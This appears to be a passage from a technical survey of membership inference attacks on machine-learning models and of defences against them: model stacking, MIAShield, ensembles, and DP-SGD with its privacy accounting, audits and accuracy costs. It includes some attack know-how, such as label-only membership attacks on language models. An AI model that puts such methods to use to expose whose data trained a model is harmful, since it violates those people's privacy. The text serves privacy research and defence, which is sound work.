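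With 100,000 queries, the copy of a model for location records gave an attack accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 88.7% on the target itself. For Purchase100, the copy took a million queries and gave 85.0%, compared with 84.9% on the target. A direct attack with 10,000 queries per record would use a million queries on 100 people, so copying makes sense for an attacker who wants to test many people.

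The attack did only slightly better than the correctness rule would have on both datasets. On Texas100, it reached 76.6% accuracy with a million queries. The target was right on nearly all of its training records but only 51% of test records, so the correctness rule would have reached about 74% with one query per person. On Purchase100, the attack reached 68.0% using a copy made with 100,000 queries, compared with about 67% for the correctness rule.

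### Language models that return only text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Texts from the training data tend to get higher probabilities, and most membership attacks on language models use this. Some services apply top-k truncation by returning the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. An attacker can still read the exact probability of the next token in their text if it is on the list, and otherwise knows an upper limit for it.

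Returning only text hides more than returning the top probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) compares three older text-only attacks with four that use token probabilities. The text-only attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.55 (0.5 is chance) in three of four groups of tests and about 0.7 in the fourth. A simple attack based on the probability the model assigns to the whole text scored about 0.6 in two of the groups and about 0.8 in the other two. Withholding probabilities was therefore a fairly effective defence against the older text-only attacks.

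Newer methods try to estimate the missing probabilities. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes one, PETAL, which compares the meaning of the model's tokens with those in the attacker's text. Tokens that are close in meaning tend to have high probabilities, so a high average similarity suggests membership. A related method does the same for models fine-tuned on private data. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* itself presents an attack that questions the model to find out whether its training data covered a particular entity, rather than a single text. The attacker needs only the model's written answers, so withholding token probabilities does not stop them.

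## Model stacking and other combinations of models

Model stacking trains several models on separate parts of the data, so each record directly trains only one of them. This weakens attacks that use the posteriors, but the model that trained on a record is more confident on it, and some of that extra confidence still carries through to the final answer. Each component also learns from less data, which lowers accuracy. Averaging models that all trained on the same data raises both accuracy and leakage. MIAShield, a defence that leaves out whichever component trained on the queried record, did much better than stacking in its developers' tests, although data augmentation probably provided part of the protection.

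### One record's path through the stack

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Leaks*, proposed stacking because they wanted a defence that works for any kind of classifier. Their other proposal, dropout, randomly removes connections during training and so works only for neural networks. A developer builds the stack in three steps:

1. Split the training data into three shares with no record in common.
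2. Train a neural network on the first share and a random forest on the second.
3. Run the third share through both models, join their posteriors into one list per record, and train a logistic regression to predict the correct class from that list.

Users see only the logistic regression's posteriors. In an invented two-class example, the neural network and the random forest assign probabilities a and b to the correct class, and the logistic regression has learned to assign it 1/(1 + e^−(4a + 4b − 4)). Each first-layer model assigns 0.99 to the correct class for records it trained on.

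| Record | Neural network | Random forest | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member in the neural network's share | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Member in the random forest's share | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Member in the logistic regression's share | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Non-member | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Member, if both first-layer models had trained on it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Splitting the data lowers the final confidence in a first-layer member from 0.98 to 0.91 or 0.94, but a similar non-member gets only 0.77. Tang and colleagues also object that the first layer's leakage can pass through the logistic regression. Members in the third share are safest in this example, but in practice the logistic regression can memorise too, since with 100 classes it has 200 inputs and about 20,000 weights.

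A random forest may also be a poor choice of component. Salem and colleagues attacked a random forest trained alone on Purchase100 and achieved 100% precision (the share of records marked as members that are members) and 100% recall (the share of members found), compared with 86% on both measures for a neural network.

### The tests in *ML-Leaks*

Salem and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows about the defence and builds a stacked shadow model. The attacker then uses a small neural network to predict membership from the three largest posterior probabilities.

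Stacking reduced the attack's precision and recall by more than 30% on CIFAR-10, although the paper's introduction gives this result for CIFAR-100. On News, a set of 20,000 newsgroup posts in 20 classes, stacking reduced both by 28%, while dropout made little difference. Precision on News had been 88%, so it fell to about 60% if the 28% is in percentage points, or 63% if it is relative, compared with 50% for random guessing.

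Stacking lowered accuracy more than dropout did in several cases, notably on the Purchase datasets. Dropout raised accuracy on more than half of the datasets, for example from 72% to 83% on shopping records with 50 classes. Salem and colleagues therefore concluded that dropout is enough for neural networks and that stacking suits other kinds of model.

Their experiments don't test the second half of that conclusion directly. The undefended models were neural networks, and every stack contained one. The models also overfitted severely. The undefended CIFAR-100 network had a test accuracy of 22% and a generalisation gap of 78 points, so there was a lot of leakage to remove.

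### What splitting the data costs

In *MIAShield*, Jarin and Eshete (2022) trained the same kind of network on all of the data and on separate parts of it. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on a fifth of the images averaged 57.3% test accuracy, against 69.7% for a network trained on all of them. On CIFAR-100, training on a quarter of the images gave 26.6%, against 39.5% for training on all of them.

Combining the components recovers some of this loss. Jarin and Eshete's stacked models, whose first-layer components were each trained on half the data, reached 64.6% on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100. Tang and colleagues found larger losses, of about ten points on Purchase100 and CIFAR-100.

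Splitting the training data among more models reduces accuracy further, because each model has fewer examples to learn from. PATE, an older defence, trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes, which allows a differential privacy guarantee. Jarin and Eshete used 40 teachers on CIFAR-10, each with about 1,250 images, and accuracy fell to 51.9%. Some of that loss may come from the noise.

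### Leaving out the model that trained on the record

MIAShield also trains its components on separate data, but it tries to keep a member's extra confidence out of the answer. When a query arrives, the service checks whether the record is in any component's training data. If it is, the service leaves that component out and combines the answers of the others. Otherwise, it combines the answers of all the components. The answer for a member therefore comes only from models that weren't trained on that record. SELENA applies the same principle during training, then trains a single final model, so the service doesn't have to check for members when it answers queries.

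Jarin and Eshete tried several ways of recognising members. Leaving out the most confident component was right only 36% to 40% of the time. Comparing exact digital fingerprints works for unaltered records but fails if even one pixel changes. Perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints, worked best.

They compared this version with stacking on three datasets, including CH-MNIST, a set of 5,000 tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. The table shows the AUC of the strongest attack of each type.

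| Dataset and model | Test accuracy | AUC using posteriors | AUC using labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 69.7% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, stacking | 64.6% | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, MIAShield | 68.6% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 39.5% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, stacking | 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, MIAShield | 41.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| CH-MNIST, undefended | 83.8% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
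| CH-MNIST, stacking | 81.8% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| CH-MNIST, MIAShield | 81.6% | 0.51 | 0.52 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, stacking reduced AUC above chance by more than half for attacks that use posteriors, but by less than a tenth for label-only attacks. The stacked CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 97.4% of its training images, so its generalisation gap was 33 points, wider than the undefended model's 29. On CH-MNIST the stacked model's gap was only two points, and label-only attacks did little better than chance.

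The original design may work better than it did in this test. Jarin and Eshete gave half of the data to each first-layer model, which apparently left no separate data for the logistic regression. If the regression was trained on the same records as the first-layer models, it would have learned to favour whichever model was more confident, usually the one that had memorised the record.

MIAShield's results are also hard to attribute to its central idea. Jarin and Eshete trained its components on shifted, rotated and zoomed copies of the images, which raised the components' accuracy by about eight points on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100. They don't describe using augmentation for the undefended or stacked models. Rahmani and colleagues found that augmentation alone can greatly reduce leakage.

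One of their tests with altered images suggests that augmentation mattered here too. The attacker sent each image along with four copies shifted by one pixel. Half the images were members, and the perceptual hash made the right decision on about 70% of the queries. If it was right about every original and every non-member, it recognised only a quarter of the shifted copies of members. The attack's AUC was still only 0.49 to 0.53, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 without the defence. Since the component trained on an image usually helped answer queries for its shifted copies, something other than excluding that component must have provided much of the protection.

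Checking for members could also reveal membership through response times, because a search through exact fingerprints can stop early when it finds a match but has to run to the end for a non-member. Jarin and Eshete shuffle the fingerprints before each search to make the times less predictable, but they acknowledge that this may not remove the risk entirely.

### Averaging models that share their data

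Developers usually combine neural networks by training several, each on the full dataset and from a different random starting point, and averaging their posteriors. He et al. tested a version of this method, which they called stacking. Rezaei et al. studied why such ensembles can leak more membership information than a single network.

They found that the main cause is how often the networks agree on the correct answer. Suppose there are two classes and each of ten networks gives 0.95 to the class it predicts. All ten classify a member correctly, so their average confidence in the correct class is 0.95. Only seven classify a non-member correctly, so the average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Any one of those seven gives 0.95 to both records, so its confidence alone does not distinguish them. The average is higher for members because more networks tend to classify them correctly.

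Rezaei and colleagues measured the effect with an attack that compares the target's confidence in a record with the average confidence of shadow models that did not train on it. The table shows the share of members the attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.78% | 0.54% |
| Ten networks, same data, averaged | 6.56% | 5.10% |
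| Ten networks, random samples of the data | 1.72% | 4.52% |
| Ten networks, separate parts of the data | 6.77% | 5.84% |
| Ten networks, same data, one network's confidence returned | 0.19% | 0.13% |

Averaging ten networks made the share of identified members more than eight times as large on each dataset. Splitting the data did not help by this measure, even though only one of the ten networks had trained on any given member. This may be because averaging cancels random differences between networks, which makes a small rise in confidence easier to detect. Rezaei and colleagues found that splitting the data could reduce leakage as measured by AUC, but that it also reduced accuracy.

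The last row is their own defence. The service averages the posteriors to choose a label, then returns the posteriors of the most confident network that agrees with that label. The label doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same and the correctness rule works as well as before. An attacker who can query the networks separately can also compute the average anyway.

Early stopping also helps, because networks that have barely begun to overfit agree almost as often on new records as on members. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of networks stopped after five epochs was slightly less accurate than a single network trained for 81 epochs, but leaked less. On datasets where the networks rarely disagreed, including Texas100, averaging had little effect on accuracy or leakage.

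### Several models exposed from one dataset

An organisation may use the same records to train models for different tasks and offer each one separately. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, proved that an additional model can never reduce the best possible attacker's advantage, since the attacker is free to ignore it. If the models leak independently once membership is fixed, their likelihood ratios multiply:

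log Λ = log Λ₁ + log Λ₂ + … + log Λₖ.

Two models that each give a ratio of 3 would together give 9 if their leakage were independent. Models trained on the same records leak overlapping information, so Huang and colleagues also derived an amplification factor that accounts for correlation. For k models with equally strong leakage and a correlation of ρ between every pair, their formula reduces to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, three models give a factor of 1.5, and the factor stays below 2 however many models are combined.

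Their main experiment used UTKFace, a set of more than 23,000 face photographs, with separate networks to predict age, gender and race. The attack AUC was 0.767, 0.657 and 0.793 against the individual networks and 0.925 against all three together. At a false positive rate of 1%, the joint attack identified 10.5% of members, about twice as many as the best single-model attack. When the networks returned only their predictions, without posteriors, the joint attack's AUC fell to 0.775, still above the 0.694 of the best single-model attack.

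The evidence that dissimilar tasks leak more together is weaker. On CelebA, another set of face photographs, adding a model that detects big noses to one that predicts gender raised the attack's AUC by 0.158, while adding one that detects hats raised it by only 0.017. But the attack's AUC was already 0.649 on the nose model alone, compared with 0.521 on the gender model alone and about 0.68 on the pair, so most of the increase could have come from the nose model's own leakage.

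Using one network for all three UTKFace tasks leaked less than using three separate networks (joint AUC of 0.799 against 0.960), but the shared network was less accurate at predicting race (62.5% against 75.4%). These results also give developers who use stacking or averaging good reason to keep the component models private and return only the combined answer.

### A combination for language models

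Combining models remains a common defence. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists ensembles and distillation as one of four families of defence against membership inference. *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (Fu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) adapts ensembles to language models. The system sends each question to a model fine-tuned on private data and to the same model without fine-tuning. A third model, the judge, receives both answers with each model's confidence and writes the final answer. The judge is instructed to avoid verbatim phrasing and to give less weight to answers with unusually high confidence.

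On a set of trivia questions, this lowered the AUC of a simple loss-based attack from 0.763 to 0.601. The share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate fell from 13.5% to 2.1%. Fu and colleagues report that the answers remained about as good, although every query needs three models.

They also count a fall in LiRA's AUC from 0.452 to 0.230 as their largest improvement. Both values are below chance, so an attacker who learned this from shadow models could reverse every guess and get an AUC of 0.548 without the defence and 0.770 with it. On this measure, the defence made members easier to identify.

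## How DP-SGD works and what its guarantee promises

The evidence for early stopping, truncation and stacking comes only from tests, so a better attack could always defeat them. DP-SGD's clipping and noise make it possible to prove an upper limit on the success of any membership inference attack. This limit is strict when ε is 1 and almost useless when ε is 8, although attacks in most experiments fall far short of it. The guarantee covers single records, so it can fail to protect people who contributed many. It holds only if the developer has implemented DP-SGD and added up the privacy loss correctly.

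### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm, not of a finished model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two datasets adjacent if one contains a record that the other lacks and they otherwise match. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair d and d′ and every set S of possible models,

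Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Training involves random choices, so each possible outcome has a probability. Adding or removing one record changes that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and training without a particular record produces a certain kind of model 10% of the time. With the record, that probability must lie between 3.7% and 27.2%.

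Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Near and Darais (2023) show why in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. A program that picks one of n people at random and publishes their data in full can satisfy the definition of differential privacy if δ is above 1/n. In DP-SGD, δ covers rare draws of the noise that reveal more than ε allows, rather than the full release of one person's data.

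Some researchers use a different definition of adjacency, in which one record replaces another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same algorithm can have an ε up to twice as large under that definition. Two published values of ε are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

After training, nobody can weaken the guarantee by analysing the model, as long as they don't go back to the training data. The same ε applies even if an attacker sends a million queries or reads every parameter. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove a general form of this rule in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*.

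### One training step

Before training, the developer sets a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η and an expected batch size L. With N training records, each step of the algorithm by Abadi and colleagues goes like this:

1. Pick each record for the batch with probability q = L/N, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
3. Replace each g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. This shortens gradients longer than C to length C and leaves the others alone.
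4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by L to get a noisy average.
7. Move the parameters by η times this average, in the opposite direction.

As an invented example, take a model with two parameters, a batch of two records and a clipping norm of 1.

| | Record A | Record B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (0, −0.5) | (3, 3.5) |
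| Length of gradient | 5 | 0.5 | |
| Clipped gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, −0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) |

Record A's gradient is five times as long as the clipping limit allows, so the program divides it by 5. Record B's is within the limit, so it stays unchanged. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. If the noise drawn is (−0.4, 0.9), the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.2) and the average over the two records is (0.1, 0.6). At a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by −0.01 and −0.06.

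Removing record A would change the clipped sum by a vector of length 1, the most any record can contribute. Noise of about the same size makes that change hard to detect. Clipping is necessary because no fixed amount of noise could hide a record with a very long gradient. If no noise were added, an observer who knew the other records could subtract their clipped gradients from the sum and see whether record A's remained.

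The noise in this example is larger than the useful signal, which is why DP-SGD needs large batches. The clipped gradients of 600 records could add up to a length of nearly 600 if they pointed the same way, while the noise would stay the same size. A low clipping norm C can distort the average gradient's direction, but raising C increases the noise proportionally. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

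### Adding up the privacy loss

Each step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and the developer has to account for all the steps together. Abadi and colleagues define the privacy loss of an outcome o as

log(Pr[M(d) = o] / Pr[M(d′) = o]).

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the same kind of quantity that LiRA estimates from a model's confidence. Here the developer calculates it for an observer who sees every noisy update and so has much more information than a LiRA attacker.

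Suppose this observer knows all the other records in the batch and subtracts their gradients from the noisy sum. The remainder, measured along the direction of the record's gradient in units of C, is noise centred on 1 if the record took part with a gradient of length C, and on 0 if it did not take part. A remainder of z gives a privacy loss of (2z − 1)/(2σ²). The loss averages 1/(2σ²) when the record took part, which is about 0.03 for a noise multiplier of 4.

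The DP-SGD run in *Semi-Leak* had a noise multiplier of 0.00001, for which the same formula gives a privacy loss of 5 × 10⁹ in a single step. The step's ε is roughly the same, because such small noise barely changes that figure and random batches barely lower it. The factor e^ε would have more than two billion digits, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

The simplest way to combine steps is to add them up. Kairouz and colleagues state the rule that k steps, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private. The rule is safe but pessimistic, since it assumes the worst outcome at every step. Abadi and colleagues introduced a better method, the moments accountant, which works in three stages:

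1. For each step and a range of values λ, compute α(λ), the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × privacy loss), for the worst pair of adjacent datasets.
2. Add up the α(λ) of all steps.
3. For a chosen ε, find the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε) over all λ. This is the δ that goes with that ε.

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" compares its moments accountant with the strong composition theorem, an older rule that already improved on basic composition. The comparison uses a sampling rate of q = 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

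| Passes through the data | Steps | ε, strong composition | ε, moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 24.22 | 2.55 |

Both columns describe the same training with the same noise, but the proofs differ. A published ε is therefore an upper limit on the leakage, and a tighter proof can lower that limit without any change to the model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer numerical accountants give tighter limits in some cases.

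### Stopping early to save privacy budget

With the moments accountant, ε grows roughly with q√T, where T is the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε, as the table shows. Early stopping therefore combines well with DP-SGD. Stopping after 100 passes rather than 400 roughly halves ε. A developer who plans a shorter run can instead keep ε the same and use less noise.

The training loop in Abadi and colleagues' software ends when the privacy budget runs out. They also fixed the number of steps and the privacy settings in advance, because choosing them during training can invalidate the accounting.

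Suppose a developer trains for 400 passes, compares all the checkpoints, as is usual, and releases the one from pass 100. The safe figure is still 2.55, because the later training steps affected the choice. If the validation records are also private, comparing the checkpoints on them adds a separate privacy loss.

### The ceiling on every attack

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would guess that a certain record is a member. The attack's TPR is the probability that training with the record produces a model in S, and its FPR is the probability that training without it does. Substituting these into the definition gives

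TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Swapping the two datasets and looking at the models outside S gives the mirror image,

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

Kairouz and colleagues proved that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if both inequalities hold for every pair of adjacent datasets and every S. Differential privacy can therefore be read as a statement about membership inference.

The two inequalities also limit attack accuracy. Adding them and rearranging gives FPR + (1 − TPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). On an equal mix of members and non-members, accuracy is 1 minus half of the left-hand side, so

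attack accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) derived this limit in terms of advantage in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. Yeom and colleagues had earlier capped the advantage at e^ε − 1, but that cap exceeds 100% when ε is above 0.69, so it then places no restriction on the advantage.

The table gives the ceilings when δ is negligible. The last column shows the largest share of the attacker's accusations that could be correct if one person in a hundred is a member.

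| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest attack accuracy | Correct accusations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, the guarantee limits confident accusations much more tightly than it limits average accuracy. It caps attack accuracy at 73%, which is higher than the 67% that Tang and colleagues' best attack reached on an undefended Purchase100 model. But an attacker who tolerates only one false accusation per thousand non-members can identify at most 0.27% of members, compared with the 8.4% that LiRA identified on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. At ε = 8, the guarantee does not rule out a nearly perfect attack.

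### Why measured attacks fall short

At ε = 4, the ceiling on attack accuracy is 98%, but Tang and colleagues' best attacks on their DP-SGD models stayed below 54%.

Much of this gap arises because a real attacker knows less than the proof assumes. The proof allows for an attacker who sees the model after every step and knows every training record except the one in question. Humphries and colleagues describe a membership game in which this attacker only has to decide which of two candidate records completed the training set, and they consider such an attacker unrealistically strong in most cases. Tang and colleagues' attacker saw only the finished model's output for one query per record.

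The ceiling has to hold even for the most exposed record possible, one whose gradient reaches the clipping norm at every step and resembles no other record's gradient. Most real records have gradients that partly agree with those of similar records and often shrink as the model learns. An average over thousands of ordinary records is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the most exposed one.

Modi and colleagues review the evidence and find little support for the hope that the true ε is much smaller than the proved one. Auditors who could choose a record's gradient directly have demonstrated leakage within about 30% of the proved ε. Later audits came similarly close while seeing only the final model, in one case using only a planted image. Low attack accuracy at ε = 4 is therefore weak evidence that no attack could do better, even though it is good evidence about the attacks tested.

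### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies equally to every record, including the unusual ones that early stopping can leave exposed. It also covers every attack, including future ones, so adaptive attacks need no separate analysis. Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training method and can read the model's parameters. They even allow for an attacker who controls all the other training records, which can happen when developers collect data from the public.

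The standard accounting also treats every intermediate model as public. Publishing checkpoints, which helps attackers against ordinary models, doesn't increase the ε of a DP-SGD model.

### People with many records

The definition protects a single record, but one person may have several. Each record in Texas100 describes a hospital stay, so a patient with ten stays could have ten records. If ε is 1 for each record, it is 10 for all ten together, and δ grows as well. A model could therefore satisfy the guarantee for each stay and still reveal that the patient was in the data.

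Near and Darais discuss this problem under the name "unit of privacy", and argue that the choice of unit in many ways matters more than ε. In their example, a customer bought 610 of the 632 spiced coffees a company sold in a month. Protecting each purchase could hide whether the customer bought 610 or 611, but not whether they bought a few or hundreds. A developer can protect each person, not just each record, by keeping at most k records per person and adding enough noise to hide all k. For text and images, the right unit is often unclear, because one person's email may describe another person.

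### Records that resemble each other

Differential privacy limits what an attacker learns from a record's own presence in the training data, but it doesn't prevent them from learning about a group the record belongs to. Suppose every training record comes from one hospital, and the model picks up that hospital's habits. An attacker who notices this can guess that any patient of that hospital is a member, and could make the same guess about a patient whose record the developer had left out.

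Humphries and colleagues ran existing attacks on six real datasets. In their most extreme test, they used a clustering algorithm to split records by similarity into members and non-members, and the attacks could identify members perfectly even with differentially private training. They also tested more natural differences, such as training on patients from one health region and testing on patients from elsewhere. When all n records depend on each other, the worst-case limit grows from ε to a value proportional to nε, which is far too large to be useful.

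This is consistent with the theory, because the ceilings in the table assume that the record's presence is the only systematic difference between the two cases. If members and non-members come from populations that differ in other ways, the attacker can also use those differences to tell them apart.

### Tuning and implementation

Developers usually train a private model several times, with different learning rates, batch sizes and clipping norms, and keep the best result. Every trial on the private data uses some of the privacy budget, even if nobody outside sees the model, because its result affects the final choice. With the settings in the accounting table, four trials of 100 passes each have a combined ε of 2.55, the same as one run of 400 passes, although each trial alone has an ε of 1.26. Abadi and colleagues point out that other methods use less of the budget when the developer releases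 only the best model. Tuning on public data uses none of it.

Software mistakes can also void the guarantee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites privacy bugs in many implementations of differential privacy, including DP-SGD. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) warns that DP-SGD may not be enough for a large model that has a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, or special layers such as batch normalisation. A tokenizer built from private text, for example, uses that text outside the training loop, where DP-SGD adds no noise.

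The accounting above assumes that the program picks each record independently at every step. Many programs, including the one Abadi and colleagues used, instead shuffle the dataset and divide it into batches of equal size, which is faster. Modi and colleagues explain that the usual formula does not formally apply to shuffled batches, so an ε calculated this way is only an estimate. They used independent sampling in their own experiments.

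### How auditors test the claim

An audit turns the ceiling around. If an attack does better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. The usual procedure, as Modi and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

1. Choose a canary, such as an image with a wrong label, which a model can learn only by memorising it.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it.
3. Use some of these models to set a threshold on the loss for the canary.
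4. Measure the attack's TPR and FPR on the remaining models, and allow for sampling error by taking the least favourable rates that are still plausible.
5. Calculate log((TPR − δ)/FPR), or the equivalent from the mirror inequality. The true ε must be at least this large.

If an attack's true positive rate is at least 20% and its false positive rate is at most 1%, for example, the true ε is at least log 20, or about 3, so a developer who claimed an ε of 2 has made a mistake.

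Sampling error makes it hard for an audit to prove that ε is large. If an auditor trains 1,000 models without the canary and sees no false positives, the true FPR could still be about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect attack would then prove only that ε is at least about 5.8. To get around this, auditors often fit a theoretical curve to the results and extrapolate, or try many thresholds and report the best. Modi and colleagues warn that both shortcuts can inflate the result, and that the audits that came close to the proved ε used them.

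Training thousands of models also takes a lot of compute. One-run audits plant many canaries in a single training run, each included or left out at random, and count how many the attack classifies correctly. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) presents a one-run audit of DP-SGD that recovers between 63% and 84% of the theoretical ε when the auditor can observe the training. It also tests a program that clips gradients at C but scales the noise for a clipping norm of C/2.

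| Implementation | True ε | Lower limit, Steinke and colleagues' earlier audit | Lower limit, *Let's Ask Gauss* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 6.65 |
| Noise too small by half | 21.98 | 5.54 | 15.84 |

The developer would believe that ε was 8 in both cases. The newer audit detects the error and so refutes the guarantee. The earlier one misses it because 5.54 is below 8, so passing an audit does not confirm that a guarantee holds.

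Modi and colleagues provide another example of this limit. Their version of DP-SGD periodically scores each record, using only that record and the current noisy model, and stops training on the highest-scoring ones. They prove that this filtering leaves ε unchanged. Yet several existing audits, using canaries planted as ordinary inputs, then measured an ε close to zero. The filtering reduced accuracy only slightly. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have made the model more private than their proof can show, or may simply remove the sort of record that auditors plant.

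Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, add that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries, and that one-run audits have fundamental limits. They also found that attacks look stronger than they are when researchers draw the training sets of all their shadow models from one fixed dataset, as they usually do, because the sets overlap and the models vary too little. If each model trains on half of the dataset and all the variation comes from this sampling, the paper's formula implies that a true AUC of 0.70 would appear as about 0.77.

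Other auditors examine the code more directly. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes inspecting an algorithm's internal state during routine software testing, which can locate an error as well as detect it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) audits single updates from the public code of four methods based on DP-SGD and compares the leakage with each method's claimed guarantee.

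### Official guidance

NIST published the final version of its guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. NIST says its changes to the draft made the language more precise.

In their draft, Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. They note that many organisations have used values up to 20, but that values towards the upper end do not always give meaningful protection. They don't set a fixed limit, because the effect of ε depends heavily on the situation. They recommend protecting all of a person's records together by default, and they advise developers to use well-tested software libraries instead of writing their own.

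The draft recommends converting guarantees to the same δ, usually 10⁻⁵, before comparing them, and publishing the original settings so that others can repeat the calculation. It also calls for future standards to include software audits and tests of how much privacy a system provides in practice.

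## What DP-SGD costs in accuracy at a meaningful privacy budget

On small sets of shopping, hospital and location records, DP-SGD at ε = 4 lowered test accuracy by 15 to 29 points. On the one dataset where the effects of clipping and noise can be separated, clipping provided most of the measured protection and caused less than a third of the accuracy loss. The noise, which the privacy guarantee requires, caused the rest of the loss. Better training methods and pretraining on public images have reduced the loss on CIFAR-10 to one or two points, but these improvements have not carried over reliably to medical images.

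### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping lowers accuracy because it shrinks the long gradients that unusual records produce. Suppose a batch contains 90 records of a common type, each with a gradient of length 1, and 10 of a rare type, each with a gradient of length 9 in another direction. In ordinary training, the gradients of each type add up to a length of 90. With a clipping norm of 1, the total for the common records stays at 90, but the total for the rare ones falls to 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in each direction, the common total is 18 times that and the rare total only twice.

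DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for people in a small group than for everyone else. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports that a gender classifier trained with DP-SGD lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. The privacy guarantee makes this hard to fix, because a model that learned a great deal from a handful of records would reveal that they were in the data.

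Noise does more damage in large models because DP-SGD adds it to every parameter. With d parameters, a noise multiplier of σ and a clipping norm of C, the noise has a total length of about σC√d, while the summed gradients from a batch of 1,000 records have a length of at most 1,000C. If σ is 1, the noise has a length of about 510C in a network with 260,000 parameters and 11,300C in one with 129 million. The larger network therefore starts at a great disadvantage, though it can still learn something because random noise partly cancels over many steps.

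Small datasets need more noise for the same guarantee. Since ε grows roughly with the sampling rate times the square root of the number of steps, the noise multiplier has to be roughly proportional to

√(E × L / N) / ε,

where E is the number of passes through the data, L the batch size and N the number of records. With a tenth of the records, a developer needs about three times the noise. Longer training also needs more, so a private model often has to stop while it is still improving.

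Developers must also replace batch normalisation, for example with group normalisation, which rescales each image using only its own values. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026), a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 3 reached 55.2% accuracy with no normalisation, 66.5% with group normalisation and 68.3% with input features rescaled using privately estimated averages.

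### How much is clipping and how much is noise

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, tested DP-SGD against nine attacks, including LiRA with 128 shadow models trained with the same defence as the target. They compared it with their own defence, HAMP, which trains a model to be less confident and then replaces its posteriors with low-confidence ones that keep the classes in the same order.

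In Chen and Pattabiraman's tests, the best attack on models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4 identified an average of 0.36% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. This was the lowest figure for any defence they tested, compared with 0.8% for HAMP and 13.48% for undefended models. However, DP-SGD reduced accuracy by an average of 23.84 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for HAMP. DP-SGD's averages exclude the CIFAR datasets, unlike the others, because Chen and Pattabiraman left it out of those tests due to its large accuracy loss.

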